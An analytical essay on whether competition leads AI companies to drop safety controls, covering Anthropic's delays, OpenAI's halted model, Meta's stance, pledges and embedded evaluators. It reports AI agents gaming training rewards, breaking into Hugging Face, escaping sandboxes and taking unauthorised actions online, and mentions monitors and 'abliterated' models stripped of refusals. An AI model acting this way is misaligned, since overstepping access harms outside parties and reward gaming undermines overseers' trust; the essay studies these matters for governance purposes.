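Anthropic published its prospectus on 26 October 2026, and 93 of its 335 pages describe risks to the business, which a company must disclose when it sells shares to the public. Tech Trenches quotes the prospectus as warning that safety measures "could slow our capability gains relative to competitors" and cost the company revenue. NDTV Profit's *Anthropic S-1 Confronts Doomsday* reports a further warning that the rest of the industry may not adopt similar measures.

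Boston 25 News' *Risks spelled out for Anthropic investors include blowback from runaway AI* reports that Anthropic also told investors an accident at any leading developer could damage the whole industry's reputation and bring sweeping regulation, even if its own models did no harm. This resembles the two airlines' problem, where one company's precautions are worth less if another takes none.

Zvi, in *Anthropic Files Its S-1*, points to another passage, where Anthropic says it expects to lose to its rivals if it doesn't achieve recursive self-improvement, in which AI builds and improves its own successors. If Anthropic believes this, it is under competitive pressure to pursue one of the developments it considers most dangerous.

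A false statement in a prospectus can lead to legal trouble, so these warnings deserve more trust than a statement in an essay. But lawyers also like to list every conceivable risk. Jay Ritter, an expert on share offerings, told CBS News that companies commonly disclose a sprawling set of them (*Anthropic's IPO filing lists 93 pages of risks*). A warning that safety could make the company lose its position shows that Anthropic sees the trade-off, but not that it has given up a safeguard because of it.

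### How experts rate the danger of racing

Outside experts take competition seriously too. For *Prioritization of Risks from Artificial Intelligence*, Saeri, Graham and colleagues (2026) asked 272 AI experts to rate 24 risks. They ran three rounds in late 2025 using the Delphi method, in which experts give ratings and reasons anonymously, read one another's answers and can then revise their own. One of the risks was "competitive dynamics", in which developers or states race for advantage and become more likely to release unsafe systems.

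The experts gave competitive dynamics an average severity of 3.49 out of 5, tied with dangerous AI capabilities for the highest on the list. They estimated a 16.6% chance that it would lead to catastrophic harm, such as more than a million deaths or $100bn in losses, within five years if nobody took new measures against AI risks. Assuming companies and governments took pragmatic measures, the experts still put the chance above 10% for five other risks but not for competitive dynamics, so they apparently think the danger from racing can be reduced.

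These figures record the experts' beliefs, and Saeri and colleagues caution that the figures aren't calibrated estimates of real-world frequency. The category also includes races between states, and a general rating can't show whether a particular company dropped a control because of a rival. We can learn more from what companies gave up when safety and speed conflicted.

### Anthropic's delays

The table lists Anthropic's main decisions of this kind. The earliest predates the agent incidents of summer 2026 by well over a year.

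| When | What Anthropic did | How long | Reason it gave |
|---|---|---|---|
| February 2025 | Delayed Claude 3.7 Sonnet for more tests | Slightly, after almost a week of tests | People might use the model to make biological weapons |
| February 2026 | Discarded some training of Mythos Preview | Three days of training | The model was gaming its rewards |
| February to June 2026 | Held back Mythos | About four months | Too dangerous for the public |
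| April 2026 | Froze changes to its training environments | About a month | Faults were outpacing its checks |
| From April 2026 | Moved about 150 product engineers to security, reliability and privacy | Until early summer for most teams | Its exposure was growing faster than its defences |
| Summer 2026 | Paused higher-risk training environments and cybersecurity tests | Several weeks for the training environments | Its models had reached real systems during tests |
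| November 2026 | Delayed the first stage of training for its next model | At least six weeks | To hold itself to a higher standard of safety |
| November 2026 | Introduced a wait before new models can help build better ones | 14 days for each model | To help prevent recursive self-improvement |

Anthropic's 2025 delay came while competitors were hurrying to launch their own models and chief executive Dario Amodei was closing a funding round that valued the company at more than $61bn. Infobae's *El dilema de Anthropic* (2025), an Argentine report based on Bloomberg's, says that members of the safety team raised the alarm shortly before the launch. Amodei ordered thorough tests, which showed the model was less powerful than they had feared. He described the decision to delay as "painful" because of market pressure.

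By the time of the freeze in April 2026, Anthropic had been producing training environments faster than ever, and its system for checking them couldn't keep up. In some runs, Anthropic had also accidentally trained on the model's written reasoning, which it tries hard to avoid. Anthropic doesn't blame competitors for the pace, and a company with no rivals could also outgrow its checks, though it would have had less to lose by slowing the production of new environments.

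Anthropic's summer pauses were partial. The company stopped internal cybersecurity tests only briefly, and by 31 August it had resumed most of its reinforcement learning and its outside tests. Some high-risk training environments were still on hold pending human review or a better monitor.

On 30 November, Amodei announced that Anthropic had delayed the start of pretraining from November to January. Pretraining is the long first stage in which a model learns from a huge body of data. He said that no specific incident had prompted the decision and that the delay would grow if progress on safety fell short. Anthropic is using the time to move technical staff to safety and security work and to set up computing systems that better protect its model weights, according to Scripps News' *Anthropic is pausing the release of advanced AI models to improve safety*. Anthropic has also paused the general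 release of new advanced models.

Under the 14-day rule, Anthropic won't use a new frontier model for research aimed at making future models more capable until two weeks after training it. Work on safety and security is exempt, and researchers can still use older models for everything, so the rule probably slows Anthropic only slightly. If Anthropic trained four such models a year, and each made research 10% faster than the one before, it would lose about five days of progress a year. It would lose far more if a new model made research several times faster, which is the situation the rule is meant for.

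### OpenAI's pauses and the shelved model

OpenAI announced on 21 July that its agents had broken into Hugging Face, a company that hosts AI models. It paused training in August, and in September it stopped training and evaluating its most capable models for 11 days after a network fault. Both pauses came when the company was under heavy public scrutiny, so they are weaker evidence of what OpenAI would do without that scrutiny.

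On 28 September OpenAI halted the rollout of GPT-6.1 Astra after its own researchers raised safety concerns, according to KTVU's *Anthropic CEO announces delay in training company's latest AI model*. OpenAI said it had to weigh the model's capability against its unauthorised behaviour. The halt cost OpenAI revenue if customers would have paid for the new model, but the company already had GPT-6 Astra on the market. By early December Gray Swan's public tracker included results for a successor, GPT-6.2 Astra, so OpenAI lost one version of the product and perhaps ten weeks.

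So soon after the break-in at Hugging Face, the company couldn't easily have ignored researchers who thought the model exceeded its authority. A second accident would have harmed its business as well as people outside the company. The decision is good evidence that a company in a race can still hold back a finished model, but we can't tell from it how much the company acted out of concern for the public and how much out of fear of the consequences for itself.

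### What continued in the meantime

Neither company stopped selling new models for long. Anthropic released Claude Opus 5.5 on 22 September, ten days after Amodei's first essay calling on the industry to slow down. It released Fable 5.2 and Mythos 5.2 on 9 November, ten days before Anthropic's shares began trading. OpenAI released GPT-6 Astra in September, and Google was preparing Gemini 4 Argon, which was still in an evaluation period when Zvi wrote about the prospectus.

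Tech Trenches argues from these dates that the products that would sell that quarter shipped on schedule, and that only a training run nobody could see was delayed. The dates are a fair objection to any claim that Anthropic slowed down across the board, but they are a poor measure of the sales lost to the pretraining delay. Starting pretraining in January instead of November will delay a model's release in 2027, not in November 2026, so any lost sales will come later.

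A company that withholds a model from the public gives up revenue but can still use the model to speed up its research. In a race to build better AI, this sets the company back much less than pausing training would. According to Business Standard, staff at Anthropic and OpenAI have questioned whether they can safely release their most advanced internal models, some of which are reportedly far more capable than the public ones.

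### What the delays cost

Amodei called a six-week delay "substantial" because American developers are rarely more than a few months apart. If Anthropic were three months ahead, the delay would use up nearly half of its lead. He has claimed that holding back Mythos probably used up a significant part of a several-month lead. In *We Must Pace the Frontier, Part 2*, Amodei (2026) writes more generally that Anthropic has often given up revenue or much of its commercial lead for its mission. These are his own estimates, and he has an interest in making the sacrifices look large.

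Anthropic's published figures don't isolate the effect of a pause, so they don't show whether customers moved to competitors while the company was busy with security. Zvi reports that revenue grew 45% in the third quarter of 2026, the quarter of the summer pauses, and considers this slow by the company's standards. He attributes the slowdown to causes other than the pauses, including a run of Claude models that people disliked, terms on data retention, and the quality of OpenAI's Astra.

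The cost also depends on how the company uses its computers in the meantime. Anthropic has signed cloud contracts worth around $450bn and must pay for most of that capacity whether or not it uses it. Leaving the machines idle for six weeks would waste a lot of money, but if Anthropic used them to serve customers or improve existing models, it would mainly lose time. It could also afford to wait, since it had about $131bn in cash and short-term investments at the end of June.

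Investors didn't seem to mind the announcement, and Anthropic's shares rose 15.9% that day. But Tech Trenches points out that the index provider MSCI was adding the shares to its global indexes at that day's close, which forced some funds to buy them. Part of the news was also already public, because the prospectus had mentioned a delay of more than a month. The rise is therefore only weak evidence that slowing down costs a company little, and it doesn't show that slowing down is profitable.

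### Whether anyone can check

Anthropic itself supplied the dates of its pretraining delay. Tech Trenches objects that nobody outside the company saw the original schedule or will see the training start, and that Anthropic alone decides when it has done enough. The 14-day rule has the same weakness, because the company decides which research counts as capabilities and which as safety. According to Tech Trenches, Amodei's essay doesn't mention a published log or anyone who checks compliance.

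Even this critic believes that Anthropic moved something, given the legal risk of misleading investors. The prospectus also makes it less likely that Anthropic invented the delay for the November essay, since it disclosed the decision five weeks earlier. In the prospectus, the delay's only stated purpose was to protect the model weights from theft. Amodei's essay added a second purpose, which was to better align the model with human values and intentions.

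Outsiders could verify such claims if Anthropic let them. METR spent 12 August to 29 October inside the company, reviewing internal data and interviewing staff, but it was studying the pace of progress. An evaluator with similar access could compare the training schedule before and after a delay and check the records of which jobs used a new model. Until an evaluator does this, competitors deciding whether to slow down too must rely on Anthropic's own account, which makes cooperation harder even if that account is accurate.

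Critics also suspect the timing of Anthropic's warnings about AI. Tech Trenches notes that they have repeatedly come close to a product launch or a financing event, and Anthropic (2026) submitted a confidential draft of its prospectus on 1 June. The blog admits that it can't prove anyone planned this. The warnings could easily fall near such events by chance, because a company that releases models every few weeks while preparing to sell shares has few weeks without one.

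### Costs that came before public pressure

Anthropic accepted the drawbacks of the February rollback, the April freeze and the staff moves before its agents' break-ins became public at the end of July. It described all three decisions in its post of 31 August, so they probably earned it little public credit when it made them. This is evidence against the simplest account of competition, in which a company cuts every precaution that slows it down. However, the evidence comes from Anthropic, which chose what to describe when it needed to show that it had been careful.

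The rollback also came in the same month that Anthropic dropped its promise to pause in its new scaling policy. The two decisions are compatible because losing three days of training was a minor setback, while a pause of unknown length could make a company fall behind its competitors.

Much of the spring work also protected Anthropic itself. A model that learns to fool its graders is a worse product, and stolen weights would be a direct loss, so a firm that cared only about profit could have done the same work. The effort overlooked evaluations, where the people likely to be harmed were outside the company. That fits the expectation that a self-interested company protects its own weights better than other people's servers, although Anthropic may simply not have thought of the risk from evaluations.

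Self-interest explains the decision on Mythos less well. If attackers had misused the model, most of the harm would have fallen on people with no connection to Anthropic. By waiting four months, the company gave up sales, and a competitor could have used the time to catch up. Anthropic might still have feared lawsuits, regulation or damage to its reputation, but no law in force required it to wait.

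## Reasons other than competition for the differences between companies

Companies may use different controls because they disagree about what is dangerous. Anthropic waited four months to release Mythos. About two months after that wait ended, Meta's chief executive, Mark Zuckerberg, wrote in the company's August 2026 essay *The Future is for Everyone* that the most dangerous scenario would be leading AI companies training powerful models and keeping them for themselves. A company that acted on that belief would withhold fewer models than Anthropic even if it had no competitors. Companies may also leave out a control because they expect someone else to supply it, because their product makes it impossible, or because their work has outgrown their checks. It's hard for outsiders to distinguish any of these reasons from a decision to give up a control to keep pace with a rival.

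### Disagreement about the danger

Zuckerberg lists cyberattacks, biological weapons and loss of human control among his concerns about AI. But he thinks the main danger is that a few companies, governments or AI systems will hold too much power, and he proposes giving everyone capable agents that keep one another in check. In his example, if only one person had a superintelligent lawyer, they could win cases they deserved to lose, whereas the courts would become fairer if everybody had one.

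In September, Mark Zuckerberg rejected calls for an industry-wide slowdown, according to Mathur's *Zuckerberg says AI labs can self-regulate, rejects industry slowdown calls* (2026). He argued that each company already has an incentive to be careful, because people won't want agents that ignore their instructions and companies are liable for harm their systems cause. He said Meta had delayed its Muse agent for several months to work on safety and security, without asking competitors to wait too. A month later he said he was "much closer" to believing that "normal guardrails" would suffice than to an "anthropomorphic vision" of AI that acts on its own, according to The Irish Times' *Mark Zuckerberg says Meta has reached AI ‘frontier’* (2026).

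Jensen Huang, then chief executive of Nvidia, went further and put the chance that AI ends the world by 2030 at 0%, as Dina (2026) reports in *Huang said pace yourselves in August. Now he says 0%*. He wanted the industry to go as fast as it could, though weeks earlier he had said that companies should pause or pace their work if they felt out of control. His estimate was only about the end of the world and didn't cover risks such as an agent breaking into a stranger's server. Nvidia launched its own platform for confining agents that same month, which suggests that someone who dismisses the worst predictions can still want sandboxes, or at least see a business in selling them.

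Even a modest disagreement can decide whether a company adopts an expensive control. In the two-firm example, a firm without a rival would spend $25m a year on the control and avoid $30m of its own expected losses, a gain of $5m. If its leaders thought the control would prevent one fifth less harm, they would expect to save only $24m and would refuse it. They would refuse an instruction that costs $10,000 a year only if they were nearly certain that nothing could go wrong.

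Beliefs also influence which controls a company chooses. Zuckerberg promised that Meta's independent directors would approve the safety criteria for releasing models and review whether each release met them. This limits his own authority if the directors use this power. But the review he describes covers releases, so it might not apply to an agent that Meta uses only internally.

It is hard to know how much business interests influence such beliefs. Tom's Hardware's *AI safety legislation has a conflict-of-interest problem* quotes Kristy Loke, an AI governance researcher at King's College London, who thinks American companies calling for a slowdown have both safety concerns and "some commercial anxiety" about cheaper Chinese models. Companies that oppose a slowdown may also have commercial motives. Zuckerberg calls even a two-month lead "incredibly valuable", and he treats falling behind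 as a safety risk, warning that delaying American releases by a month could let foreign models race ahead.

One company's low estimate of the danger can also create competitive pressure on another. Forlini (2026), in *Meta's Muse models reach the AI frontier*, applies the idea of the weakest link to Meta, since a slowdown by every other company could fail if Meta kept going. Meta would then be acting on its beliefs, while a more worried company that gave up its slowdown would be responding to competition. The weakest-link argument is much less convincing for sandboxes, because a sandbox at Anthropic protects strangers from Anthropic's agents whatever Meta does.

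If a company leaves out a control because it believes the control is unnecessary, it should continue to do so even after its competitors adopt the control, and should change its mind when it sees evidence of harm. If competition is the reason, the company should adopt the control once its competitors do.

### When each company expects another to act

The Frontier Model Forum divides the work of securing agents among several parties. Developers anticipate how people will use their models and defend the models against prompt injection and corrupted memory. Deployers, the businesses that offer agents to users, can provide sandboxes, limited permissions, monitoring and logs. Users decide how much access to give an agent. Shops and websites that agents visit may be able to detect what an agent is authorized to do.

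The Forum's list of roles also includes the makers of tools and harnesses, but they are the only group on it without a security task. Yet the Forum considers the harness a natural place to monitor an agent and enforce limits, because the agent's actions pass through it. The list leaves out organisations that test models. A contract could assign these jobs, but a company relying on the list alone could reasonably think they belonged to someone else.

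Even companies that don't compete can fail to install a control because each would prefer another to pay for it. Suppose a control costs $10m and would save each company in the chain $30m, and that only one of them needs to install it. Any of them would install it if it were the only company, but in a group, each will do so only if it thinks there is more than a one-in-three chance that no other company will. Game theorists call this a volunteer's dilemma. If companies can't see one another's choices and all follow the same strategy, in equilibrium the control is missing 11% of the time with two companies and 23% of the time with four.

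Most makers of commercial agents rely on models from OpenAI, Anthropic or Google, so many of them could make the same assumption about which security controls those three have already put in place. Competition can widen the resulting gap in security, because a platform that restricts agents by default may lose customers to one that lets customers set the restrictions.

Divided responsibility should produce gaps where one company's work meets another's. Anthropic's July incidents fit this pattern because they took place in an outside tester's environment, but the configuration mistakes in its internal evaluations don't, since it had no partner to rely on there. Teams within a company can also expect each other to act first. At Anthropic, for example, some staff build training environments and others check their quality.

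### Money, staff and open weights

Lack of money is a poor explanation for a missing control at the largest companies. Meta planned $145bn of capital spending on computing in 2026, according to Forlini, and the control in the two-firm example has a direct cost of $20m, or about 0.01% of that. Lack of money is a more plausible explanation at a small company, where the 21 reviewers in the earlier monitoring example might outnumber the engineers.

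A company with enough money may still be short of staff, but it partly chooses how many people work on safety. Tom's Hardware reports that ByteDance, the Chinese owner of TikTok, set up a dedicated team to study safety risks from more capable models. If a company lacks controls because it can't afford them, it should adopt them when they become cheaper, for example when somebody publishes free software that does the job, even if no competitor has adopted them yet.

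The kind of product matters more for monitoring. Some developers, including Z.ai, publish their models' weights for anyone to download. Axios' *Zuckerberg* (2026) reports that Meta was resuming such releases with Muse Glimmer and would follow it with a version of the larger Muse Spark 1.2. Glimmer can run on a personal computer (Chan and Ortutay, *Mark Zuckerberg writes 6,500-word essay calling concentration the biggest AI risk*, 2026).

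Every request to a closed model passes through machines that the developer controls or has approved, so the developer can read an agent's actions, block any of them or suspend the account. When someone runs an open model at home, the developer can't see what the model does or stop it. If the developer discovers a fault, it can publish a corrected version, but it can't delete the old one from other people's machines.

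Users can also remove safeguards built into an open model. Some people alter the weights so that the model stops refusing harmful requests, then share the result as an "abliterated" model. Catherine Flick, a professor at the University of Staffordshire, told Tom's Hardware that this doesn't make the model more capable. Supporters say such models help security researchers, but Flick doubts that the benefit outweighs the harm.

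Whoever runs an open model can still sandbox its agent, limit its permissions and monitor it. The developer can test the model thoroughly before release, which matters more than for a closed model because the release can't be undone. Zuckerberg argues that openness improves security because more people find and fix faults. That is plausible for ordinary software flaws that defenders can patch, but openness doesn't give the developer a way to stop a particular agent.

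Publishing a model's weights explains why a developer doesn't monitor its users, but not why it doesn't monitor the agents its own staff use. Z.ai publishes weights and says it monitors internal use live. DeepSeek also publishes weights but has disclosed no plan to do this, so open weights can't explain the difference between the two companies' disclosures.

A closed product can limit monitoring as well. Meta has promised a version of Muse in which Meta itself can't see a user's data or conversations. An automatic check might still run inside the private system, but Meta's staff couldn't read the conversation to find out whether an alert was correct.

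Meta now sells a closed model, Muse Wonder, and gives away an open one, Glimmer, under the same management and against many of the same rivals. If openness prevents monitoring, Meta should monitor agents that run on Wonder through its own servers but not agents that run on Glimmer outside them. If Wonder's agents also go unmonitored, something other than openness is the cause. Competition can still influence the choice between open and closed, because a company that trails its rivals can attract users by giving its model away.

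### Checks that fall behind

A control can fall behind a company's work even when the company wants it and has built it. Anthropic noticed only late in the training of Claude Sonnet 3.7 that the model tended to game its rewards. It then expanded its monitoring from a handful of classifiers to an automated review of every training environment, before and during training. By spring 2026 the company was producing environments faster than this system could vet them. The automated part could be scaled up, but a person still had to judge each flagged environment.

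If reviewers can check 100 flags a week and receive 120, they will be 1,040 flags behind after a year, or more than ten weeks' work. They can shorten the queue by spending less time on each flag or dismissing doubtful ones. Anthropic's reviewers wrongly dismissed some flags, but the company doesn't attribute this to time pressure, and a reviewer with plenty of time can also misjudge a flag.

Anthropic also found that messy code had accumulated in the systems that ran its training environments, and its security team concluded that staff were using more autonomous agents than older methods of access control and monitoring could handle. These problems build up without anyone deciding to accept a risk. They leave gaps in existing controls, especially in the newest and fastest-growing work.

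Competition may still be the reason the work grew so quickly. A company that values a two-month lead as highly as Zuckerberg does will be reluctant to slow down until its reviewers catch up. Anthropic's freeze in April shows that it was willing to stop for a month once it recognised the problem, but fear of competitors may have delayed that decision. Competition contributed to the backlog if managers knew about the queue and refused to pause because a rival was about to launch. Poor oversight is the better explanation if they learned of it late and acted promptly. Internal records could show which of these happened.

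### Evidence that would separate the causes

The table shows what each explanation predicts if it is the main cause.

| Main cause | A company with no close rival | Controls that cost almost nothing | After a rival adopts a costly control |
|---|---|---|---|
| Competition | Adopts more controls | Usually in place | More likely to adopt it too |
| Leaders see little danger | Adopts no more | Missing where they see no danger | Little change |
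| Divided responsibility | Has the same gaps | Missing where companies' work meets | Little change until someone assigns the job |
| Limited means or an open product | Has the same limits | In place where the product allows them | Can't follow, or has to wait for a cheaper version |
| Backlog | Has gaps if it grows quickly | Missing until someone notices | Adopts it, but covers only part of its work |

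Developers with no close rival are hard to find, but public bodies can partly serve as a comparison. In August 2026 the UK's AI Security Institute, a government body that sells no AI product, reported that Claude Mythos 5 had taken unauthorised actions on the live internet during a test in which the institute had deliberately given it internet access. Commercial rivalry can't directly explain the institute's choice of safeguards, although a tester may have to hurry if a developer is about to launch a model. This is only one case, and a survey of how public laboratories confine their agents would be much more informative.

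The omission of a control that takes almost no effort is clearer evidence of causes other than competition. In one of Anthropic's July incidents, the made-up target of the exercise shared its name with a real website. Checking the name would have taken seconds, so direct competitive pressure is a very poor explanation for the omission. The person who chose the name may have expected another team to check it.

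A company may follow another because it has learned something new. In July, OpenAI disclosed that its models had escaped a sandbox, which prompted Anthropic to investigate its own evaluations and led to its new controls. Anthropic could have learned the same lesson from the accident even if OpenAI had changed nothing afterwards. A better test of competition's effect would be a case where one company adopts a burdensome control without any accident, and its rivals follow without having learned anything new about the danger.

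OpenAI's response on outside evaluators comes closer to meeting that test. After Amodei proposed giving them extensive access to models, Sam Altman, OpenAI's chief executive, said his company would do something similar. Competition could explain this if OpenAI had been unwilling to take on the burden alone. But the company also needed to repair its reputation, because its agents had recently broken into Hugging Face.

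## What leads companies to adopt more: reputation, joint pledges and law

A firm in the two-firm example would lose $70m a year by adopting the control alone, so it will adopt only if something improves that result by more than $70m. Customers might pay more for a careful company's agents, or researchers might prefer to work there. Courts might make the firm pay for more of the harm it causes. A pledge or a law might take away the $75m of business that a rival gains by not adopting the control.

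### The Race to the Top

Anthropic's chief executive, Dario Amodei, hopes that reputation can do much to lead companies to adopt more controls. He uses the phrase "Race to the Top" for a process in which one company shows that a responsible practice is possible and market forces then push others to copy it. Anthropic has recruited thousands of people, he writes, and many came because of a practice they admired. He asks them to tell the companies they turned down that this was the reason. Almost without fail, he claims, those companies become much more interested in the practice after hearing this from a few candidates. Customers and journalists sometimes have the same effect.

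Suppose a firm with the control wins customers and recruits worth $80m a year from a rival without it. A firm that adopts alone now gains $10m instead of losing $70m. A firm that holds out while its rival adopts loses $5m instead of gaining $75m. Each firm therefore does better by adopting, whatever the other does. Once both have adopted, the first adopter no longer has an advantage in hiring, but both firms keep the control because dropping it would mean losing people to the other.

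An effect of that size is plausible in this labour market. Felstead cites a news report that Meta hired one researcher from Apple with a pay package of more than $200m. A company with a good reputation could save $70m by keeping a few such people without having to match these offers. But candidates and customers can reward a company only for practices they know about.

Zvi Mowshowitz, the newsletter writer, replies that Anthropic's "top" is "woefully inadequate". He also objects that Anthropic is racing to build superintelligence, which leads others to join the race. Amodei partly agrees, accepting that a leading company does more to raise other companies' standards but also speeds up the whole field. He adds that a company can still raise standards to some extent without being in the lead, which Mowshowitz takes as a reason not to race for first place.

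The example shows how both could be partly right. If neither firm adopts the control, each has a 4% chance of a $10bn accident every year, and the chance of at least one accident in ten years is about 56%. If both adopt it, the chance falls to about 18%. The Race to the Top would have prevented a great deal of expected harm, but an 18% chance could still be far too high. Amodei's best defence is that today's world should be compared with one in which Anthropic didn't exist. That comparison depends on how much Anthropic has accelerated AI, which nobody has measured.

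His evidence about recruits also comes from his own memory. Mowshowitz likes the idea of candidates spreading good practices but suspects that some praise a practice to fit in at Anthropic, which would mislead other companies about what matters to researchers.

### Customers, insurers and investigators

Business customers can require security controls in purchase contracts, which puts more pressure on AI companies than admiration does. Many customers have reason to do so. In a Forrester survey reported by ITWeb, a South African technology news site, 49% of security decision-makers named agentic AI as a concern. But customers pay mainly for their own protection, so contracts should improve the security of products faster than that of internal deployment.

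Insurance can lead more companies to adopt controls if insurers inspect what they cover. *A Plan to Fund Independent Assessments of General-Purpose AI* (Koivula and Tlaie, 2025) describes a fatal boiler explosion at a German brewery in 1865. Afterwards, more than 20 entrepreneurs founded an association to inspect and insure boilers, and it grew into the TÜV inspection system.

In the two-firm example, a fair insurer would charge a firm $40m a year to cover its $1bn share of the harm, or $10m if the firm had the control. The $30m saving equals what the firm would have gained from the control without insurance, so insurance wouldn't change its decision. If the insurer couldn't tell whether the control was in place, it would charge the same premium either way, and the firm would have even less reason to adopt the control.

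Compulsory insurance for the full $10bn would make the control worth adopting, provided that the firm were also liable for the full amount. Adopting it would cut the fair premium from $400m to $100m, and this $300m saving is far more than the $100m cost of adopting alone. This would work even for a firm worth $2bn, which could not pay for such an accident itself. The premium would be hard to set, however. Boilers exploded often enough for insurers to learn the odds, but there is no record of $10bn accidents caused by AI agents.

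Investigations raise companies' expected liability more directly. The Federal Trade Commission has opened an industry-wide probe of AI developers, according to Tom's Guide's *OpenAI and Anthropic have a plan to stop AI from going rogue*. California's attorney general, Rob Bonta, subpoenaed OpenAI over incidents involving its models and joined more than 20 other state attorneys general in calling on Congress to regulate large AI models.

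In November, California sued OpenAI. According to ITPro's *OpenAI pens AI safety agreement with four firms*, Bonta described the break-in at Hugging Face as one of 80 incidents that showed a "loss of control", and blamed a culture that puts growth and rapid development ahead of safety. OpenAI can contest these allegations in court, but even an uncertain threat of liability can change a firm's decision. The firm in the example, which bears 10% of the harm, would adopt the control alone if it saw about a 26% chance that courts would make it pay for the other 90%.

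A lawsuit can also force a company to hand over the internal records that would show whether managers knowingly left out a control to save time.

### Two White House agreements

A joint pledge could remove the disadvantage of adopting security controls alone, because every company that signs promises to accept the same burdens. The White House has obtained two such pledges from AI companies.

| | 2023 commitments | Accord of 29 September 2026 |
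|---|---|---|
| Companies | 15 in 2023, and Apple in 2024 | Anthropic, Google, Meta, Nvidia, OpenAI and xAI |
| Text | Eight commitments, including adversarial testing, watermarks, public reporting and security for model weights | One page with four layers: internal controls, an internal team that checks them, an outside auditor or evaluator, and an independent board committee |
| Next step | An executive order, which President Trump later overrode | Regular meetings on standards, and possibly laws or regulations |
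| Legal penalty for breaking it | None | None |

The newer text comes closer to addressing overreaching agents. It commits companies to ensuring that their models "do not hack or access technical systems in unintended ways", as quoted in The Western Journal's *White House Releases 4-Point AI Accord Signed by Trump and Industry Leaders* (2026). But it specifies only a result, not any particular control. A company could make this promise without blocking outbound traffic or running a live monitor, and outsiders might learn that these controls were missing only after an agent had broken into something. None of the four layers mentions model weights, which the 2023 commitments did cover.

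Fewer companies signed the 2026 accord than made the 2023 commitments. Microsoft and Amazon had both made the earlier commitments, but Microsoft's chief executive and Amazon's founder attended the 2026 meeting without signing, according to Hindustan Times' *Multiple AI CEOs met Trump. Only 6 signed his ‘super intelligence’ accord*.

Sanger (2026), a journalist who compared the two agreements, writes that the accord goes further because companies promised to embed outside experts who could raise the alarm. The published wording is weaker, promising "an independent external auditor or evaluator" who might not work inside the company. Business Standard's *US AI accord* also notes that the accord sets up no common auditor and no single testing method, so each company can choose its own.

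Trump said the companies would be "policing each other", which would require them to see one another's controls. The four layers give no company the right to inspect a competitor. Signing also barely changes the two-firm payoffs. A firm that signs but secretly does not adopt the controls still gains $75m, minus whatever it expects to lose if it is found out. The record of the 2023 commitments suggests that this expected loss is modest, since company documents supported only about half of the indicators on average by the end of 2024.

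David Sacks, Trump's AI adviser until early 2026, defends the accord as a way to get internal controls and external audits now, which he considers far better than waiting years for an international agreement that would probably never come. He has a good point about speed, and a pledge can help companies that would adopt a control if they trusted others to do the same. Ben Buchanan, who helped write the 2023 commitments and has since consulted for Anthropic, replied that the officials behind them already knew voluntary pledges wouldn't be enough. He thinks the advances since then make the need for federal action even clearer.

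### How embedded evaluators spread

A promise to use embedded evaluators, outside experts who work inside an AI company with access like an employee's, spread from Anthropic to OpenAI within hours. Amodei proposed them and committed Anthropic to them on 12 September. OpenAI's Sam Altman promised the same that day (Mowshowitz, 2026, *OpenAI Somewhat Embeds Good Evaluators*), but agreeing on terms took much longer.

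Anthropic first chose the consulting company Accenture, whose AI business, Faculty, leads the work. Anthropic pays for the work directly, and The Straits Times' *Anthropic picks Accenture for in-house AI safety evaluation* reports that each company expects to invest at least $1bn in the effort over five years. The two companies had already announced a joint business group in December 2025. On the day of the appointment, more than 100 researchers, including the AI pioneer Geoffrey Hinton, published a letter arguing that evaluators should have no other significant business with the companies they examine.

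Koivula and Tlaie describe a well-known precedent for this objection. The accounting firm Arthur Andersen earned millions in consulting fees from the energy company Enron while auditing its books, and ignored signs of fraud. Even without a bribe, an evaluator can lose its independence because a harsh report might upset a valuable client.

There is still a reasonable case for Accenture. It is large enough to survive losing one customer, while a small testing group that depends on AI companies for its income might not be. ITPro's *Anthropic moves fast on AI safety concerns with Accenture “embedded evaluator” partnership* reports that Anthropic also values Accenture's knowledge of how businesses use AI, and that the arrangement isn't exclusive. Anthropic says the money should eventually come from pooled or government sources, which would remove much of the problem.

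METR takes no funding from AI companies or their executives and uses its own money for this work, but critics including Sacks have questioned its independence because of its ties to Anthropic's investors and staff. Full independence is hard to find among the few people who know enough to do this work.

Another dispute was over who controls publication. Amodei had said in September that evaluators should publish key findings without editorial control by the company. But *Behind AI industry’s call for independent reviews*, a Reuters investigation carried by The Indian Express, cited unnamed people who said Anthropic and OpenAI were seeking strict control as late as 5 October. Anthropic replied that this didn't accurately describe all of its discussions. It said evaluators it had worked with before controlled their own conclusions, but it reserved the right to approve reports from new evaluators.

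The companies fear that an evaluator could take trade secrets to a competitor. They discussed having employees observe the evaluators and barring evaluators from serving at two AI companies at once. Both measures are reasonable, but employees may be less frank with an evaluator if they know a colleague is listening.

Anthropic's *An update on independent evaluators* (2026) announced an arrangement with the AI evaluator METR on 15 October. CNA's *Anthropic grants AI evaluator METR employee-level access to its models* reports that six METR employees received company hardware, office space and access to internal systems broadly comparable to that of Anthropic's own risk assessment teams. They can publish without approval. Anthropic may remove only narrow categories of information, such as customer data and some details of model architecture, and METR may say publicly whether it thinks a removal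 was justified.

UA.News' *Anthropic grants six METR researchers employee-level access* describes three tiers of access at Anthropic, with only METR in the top tier. Groups in the bottom tier, such as the biosecurity nonprofit SecureBio, carry out narrow reviews and need Anthropic's permission to publish. Accenture was therefore not in the top tier in October, although Anthropic had said in September that embedded evaluators would have access comparable to an employee's.

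On 16 November, OpenAI named four groups in *Our first phase of embedded assessments*: Apollo Research, Goodfire, METR and Transluce. Depending on the task, the groups can see saved versions of models, source code, training data and monitoring systems. METR will examine alignment and monitoring during OpenAI's largest reinforcement learning run. Transluce will look for gaps in the company's own alignment tests. Goodfire's work is mainly for OpenAI's researchers, so it is closer to technical help than to an inspection.

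Apollo Research's *A Pilot Towards Embedded Evaluations* (2026) explains that six of its staff will spend four months at OpenAI. They will study whether models try to undermine the measures that control them, and whether anyone would detect the reasoning behind an attempt. Apollo may publicly explain the conditions and limits of its work, which would let readers tell whether a finding of no problems came from a restricted search.

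OpenAI can withhold information from Apollo for reasons of security, intellectual property or technical difficulty, and it selects the employees Apollo can interview, according to Mother Jones' *OpenAI's "independent assessment" doesn't look independent at all* (2026). The magazine's parent organisation is suing OpenAI. OpenAI also acknowledged that METR's assessment would be narrower than METR had proposed. Mowshowitz welcomes the arrangement and calls the partners credible, but concludes that it falls short of the employee-like access Altman promised.

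Some experts doubt that embedding can work even on good terms. Krywko's *Can independent AI auditors keep up with frontier AI development?* quotes Maurice Chiodo, a Cambridge mathematician who says he has audited about 30 AI companies. Chiodo thinks auditors who have a desk at the company and go to staff drinks will find it hard to criticise people who have almost become their friends. He also insists that auditors need access to people above all, because a million documents can be as useless as none. These two concerns conflict, since the evaluators who learn most from employees will often be those who know them best. Rotating the evaluators might help, but some of what they had learned would be lost.

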